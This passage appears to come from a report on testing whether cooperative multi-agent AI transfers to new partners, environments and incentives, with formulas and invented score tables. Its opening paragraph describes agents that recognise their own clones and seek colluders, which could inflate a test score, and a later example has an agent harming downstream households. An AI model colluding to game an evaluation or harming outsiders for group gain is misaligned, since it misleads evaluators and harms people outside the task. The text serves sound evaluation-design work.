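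Agents can share a convention that the tester has not noticed, particularly when most of the group are copies, and this can affect several of these measures at once. One Concordia entry tried to recognise its own clones and cooperate with them, and another looked for potential colluders. They finished 20th and 23rd of 26 by Elo, but a better version of the trick could score well in a resident test. A large difference between an agent's resident and visitor scores would be a warning sign.

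A language model's training data may also include descriptions of a public benchmark. New layouts, like the two that Chirra and colleagues added to OvercookedV2, guard against this, and new rules would be even more effective.

An environment can be too easy to show whether cooperation generalises. In Cramped Room, a kitchen layout in Overcooked, ordinary self-play agents performed almost as well with new partners. Before relying on a scenario, a tester can try it with an agent known to be brittle. If that agent passes, the scenario is a poor test of transfer.

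### An eight-cell test

Zhang and colleagues tested every combination of familiar or new partners and familiar or new goal positions in their foraging game. A fuller test would also vary whether the players' interests are shared or in conflict, which gives eight conditions (2 × 2 × 2).

In one example, four growers share an orchard. A channel waters the trees, but it slowly fills with silt, and clearing it earns no direct reward. Each grower's reward is a quarter of the total harvest when interests are shared, and only its own harvest when they conflict. Everything else stays the same, so the tester can attribute differences to the incentives. The tested agent trains in the orchard under both reward rules.

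The new environment is a fishery where the shared work is mending nets. Because useful work looks different there, this is a harder test than moving the trees. A tester should say how far each new environment is from training, and whether it has a new layout, a new setting for the same problem, or new rules.

Familiar partners are agents that the tested agent trained with. They need their own training in the fishery, because otherwise they might be the cause of a poor result there. New partners should include human players and programs from other developers. In the conflicting cells, they should also include a player that always does its share, one that never does and one that reciprocates.

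To compare cells of different difficulty, the tester converts each raw result to a score:

s = 100 × (agent's return − random agent's return) / (reference agent's return − random agent's return).

The reference agent has trained in the conditions of that cell. If the fishery is just a harder place to earn points, the tested agent and the reference agent will both earn less there, so the score need not fall. When interests conflict, a selfishly trained agent can be a poor reference. Leibo and colleagues found that agents trained selfishly on a test scenario could do badly in Clean Up because they did not cooperate. The tester can therefore train one reference agent on its own reward and another on the group's, then use whichever earns more.

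The loss on transfer for a cell is then

L(partner, environment, interests) = s(familiar, familiar, interests) − s(partner, environment, interests).

This compares each cell with the one that has the same kind of interests but a familiar partner and environment. The loss is zero by definition in those two familiar cells, which leaves six to measure. It is also zero for an agent that scores 10 in every cell, so the tester must report the scores too.

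The table gives invented scores for two agents, based on their own returns, with the loss in brackets.

| Interests | Partner | Environment | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Familiar | Familiar | 92 (0) | 80 (0) |
| Shared | New | Familiar | 88 (4) | 78 (2) |
| Shared | Familiar | New | 86 (6) | 76 (4) |
| Shared | New | New | 84 (8) | 74 (6) |
| Conflicting | Familiar | Familiar | 90 (0) | 78 (0) |
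| Conflicting | New | Familiar | 86 (4) | 76 (2) |
| Conflicting | Familiar | New | 84 (6) | 74 (4) |
| Conflicting | New | New | 14 (76) | 72 (6) |
| **Average score** | | | **78** | **76** |

Agent A has the higher average and scores higher in seven of the eight cells, but it fails completely with new partners in a new environment when interests conflict. Changing only the partner lowers its score by 4 points, and changing only the environment lowers it by 6. Changing both lowers it by 76, which is 66 points more than the two separate losses combined.

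One possible reason is that A learned to spot free riders by watching who stays away from the channel. This works with strangers in the orchard, and A doesn't need it with familiar partners in the fishery, because they do their share. When strangers join A at the fishery, it has to recognise free riding in an unfamiliar form, and it ends up mending the nets alone. A tester who changed only the partners or only the environment would have missed this.

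The average within a cell can hide the same kind of failure, so testers should also report results for each type of partner. They should repeat the whole test with agents from several separate training runs, because thousands of games with a single agent show only how that agent behaves.

### Counting everyone affected

The four results to report in each cell are the agent's own return, the group's total return, how evenly the group shares that total, and the effect on outsiders. A tester can calculate a loss on transfer for each.

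For distribution, Leibo and colleagues used a measure based on the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. If m players receive returns r₁ to rₘ, none of them negative, the measure is

equality = 1 − (sum of |rᵢ − rⱼ| over all ordered pairs) / (2m × total return).

If four players receive 25 points each, equality is 1. If they receive 40, 40, 20 and 0, the differences between players add up to 280, counting each pair twice, so equality is 1 − 280/(2 × 4 × 100) = 0.65. This number doesn't show who received nothing. It is also 1 if everyone receives a single point, so it has to appear next to the total.

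Leibo and colleagues applied this measure to the background players and also recorded their average return. Agents trained on the group's reward usually left background players better off. In a game based on chicken, where mutual defection is the worst outcome, these agents raised the background players' average return considerably but made their returns slightly less equal, probably because not every background player met a cooperative partner.

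Unlike background players, outsiders take no part in the game and may not appear in a simulation unless the tester adds them. Suppose six households downstream from the fishery draw water from the same stream. They take no actions, so they cannot reward or punish the players. The next table gives invented results for two more agents in a single cell. The effect on the households is the change compared with leaving the stream alone.

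| Measure | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Own return | 30 | 25 |
| Group total | 120 | 100 |
| Equality within the group | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Effect on the six households | −60 | −4 |

Agent C persuades the group to dam the stream, which increases the catch but leaves the households short of water. C looks better than D on its own return and the group total, and equal on distribution. If a point is worth the same to everyone, the total including the households is 120 − 60 = 60 with C and 100 − 4 = 96 with D. But a total doesn't show whether an outcome is fair, so the tester should keep the four results separate even when they can be added.

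Some kinds of harm to outsiders should also be held out of training. If training penalised agents for damming streams, a good result at the fishery may mean only that they learned to leave streams alone. A stronger test would check whether they also avoid a harm that training did not cover, such as blocking the households' boats with nets.
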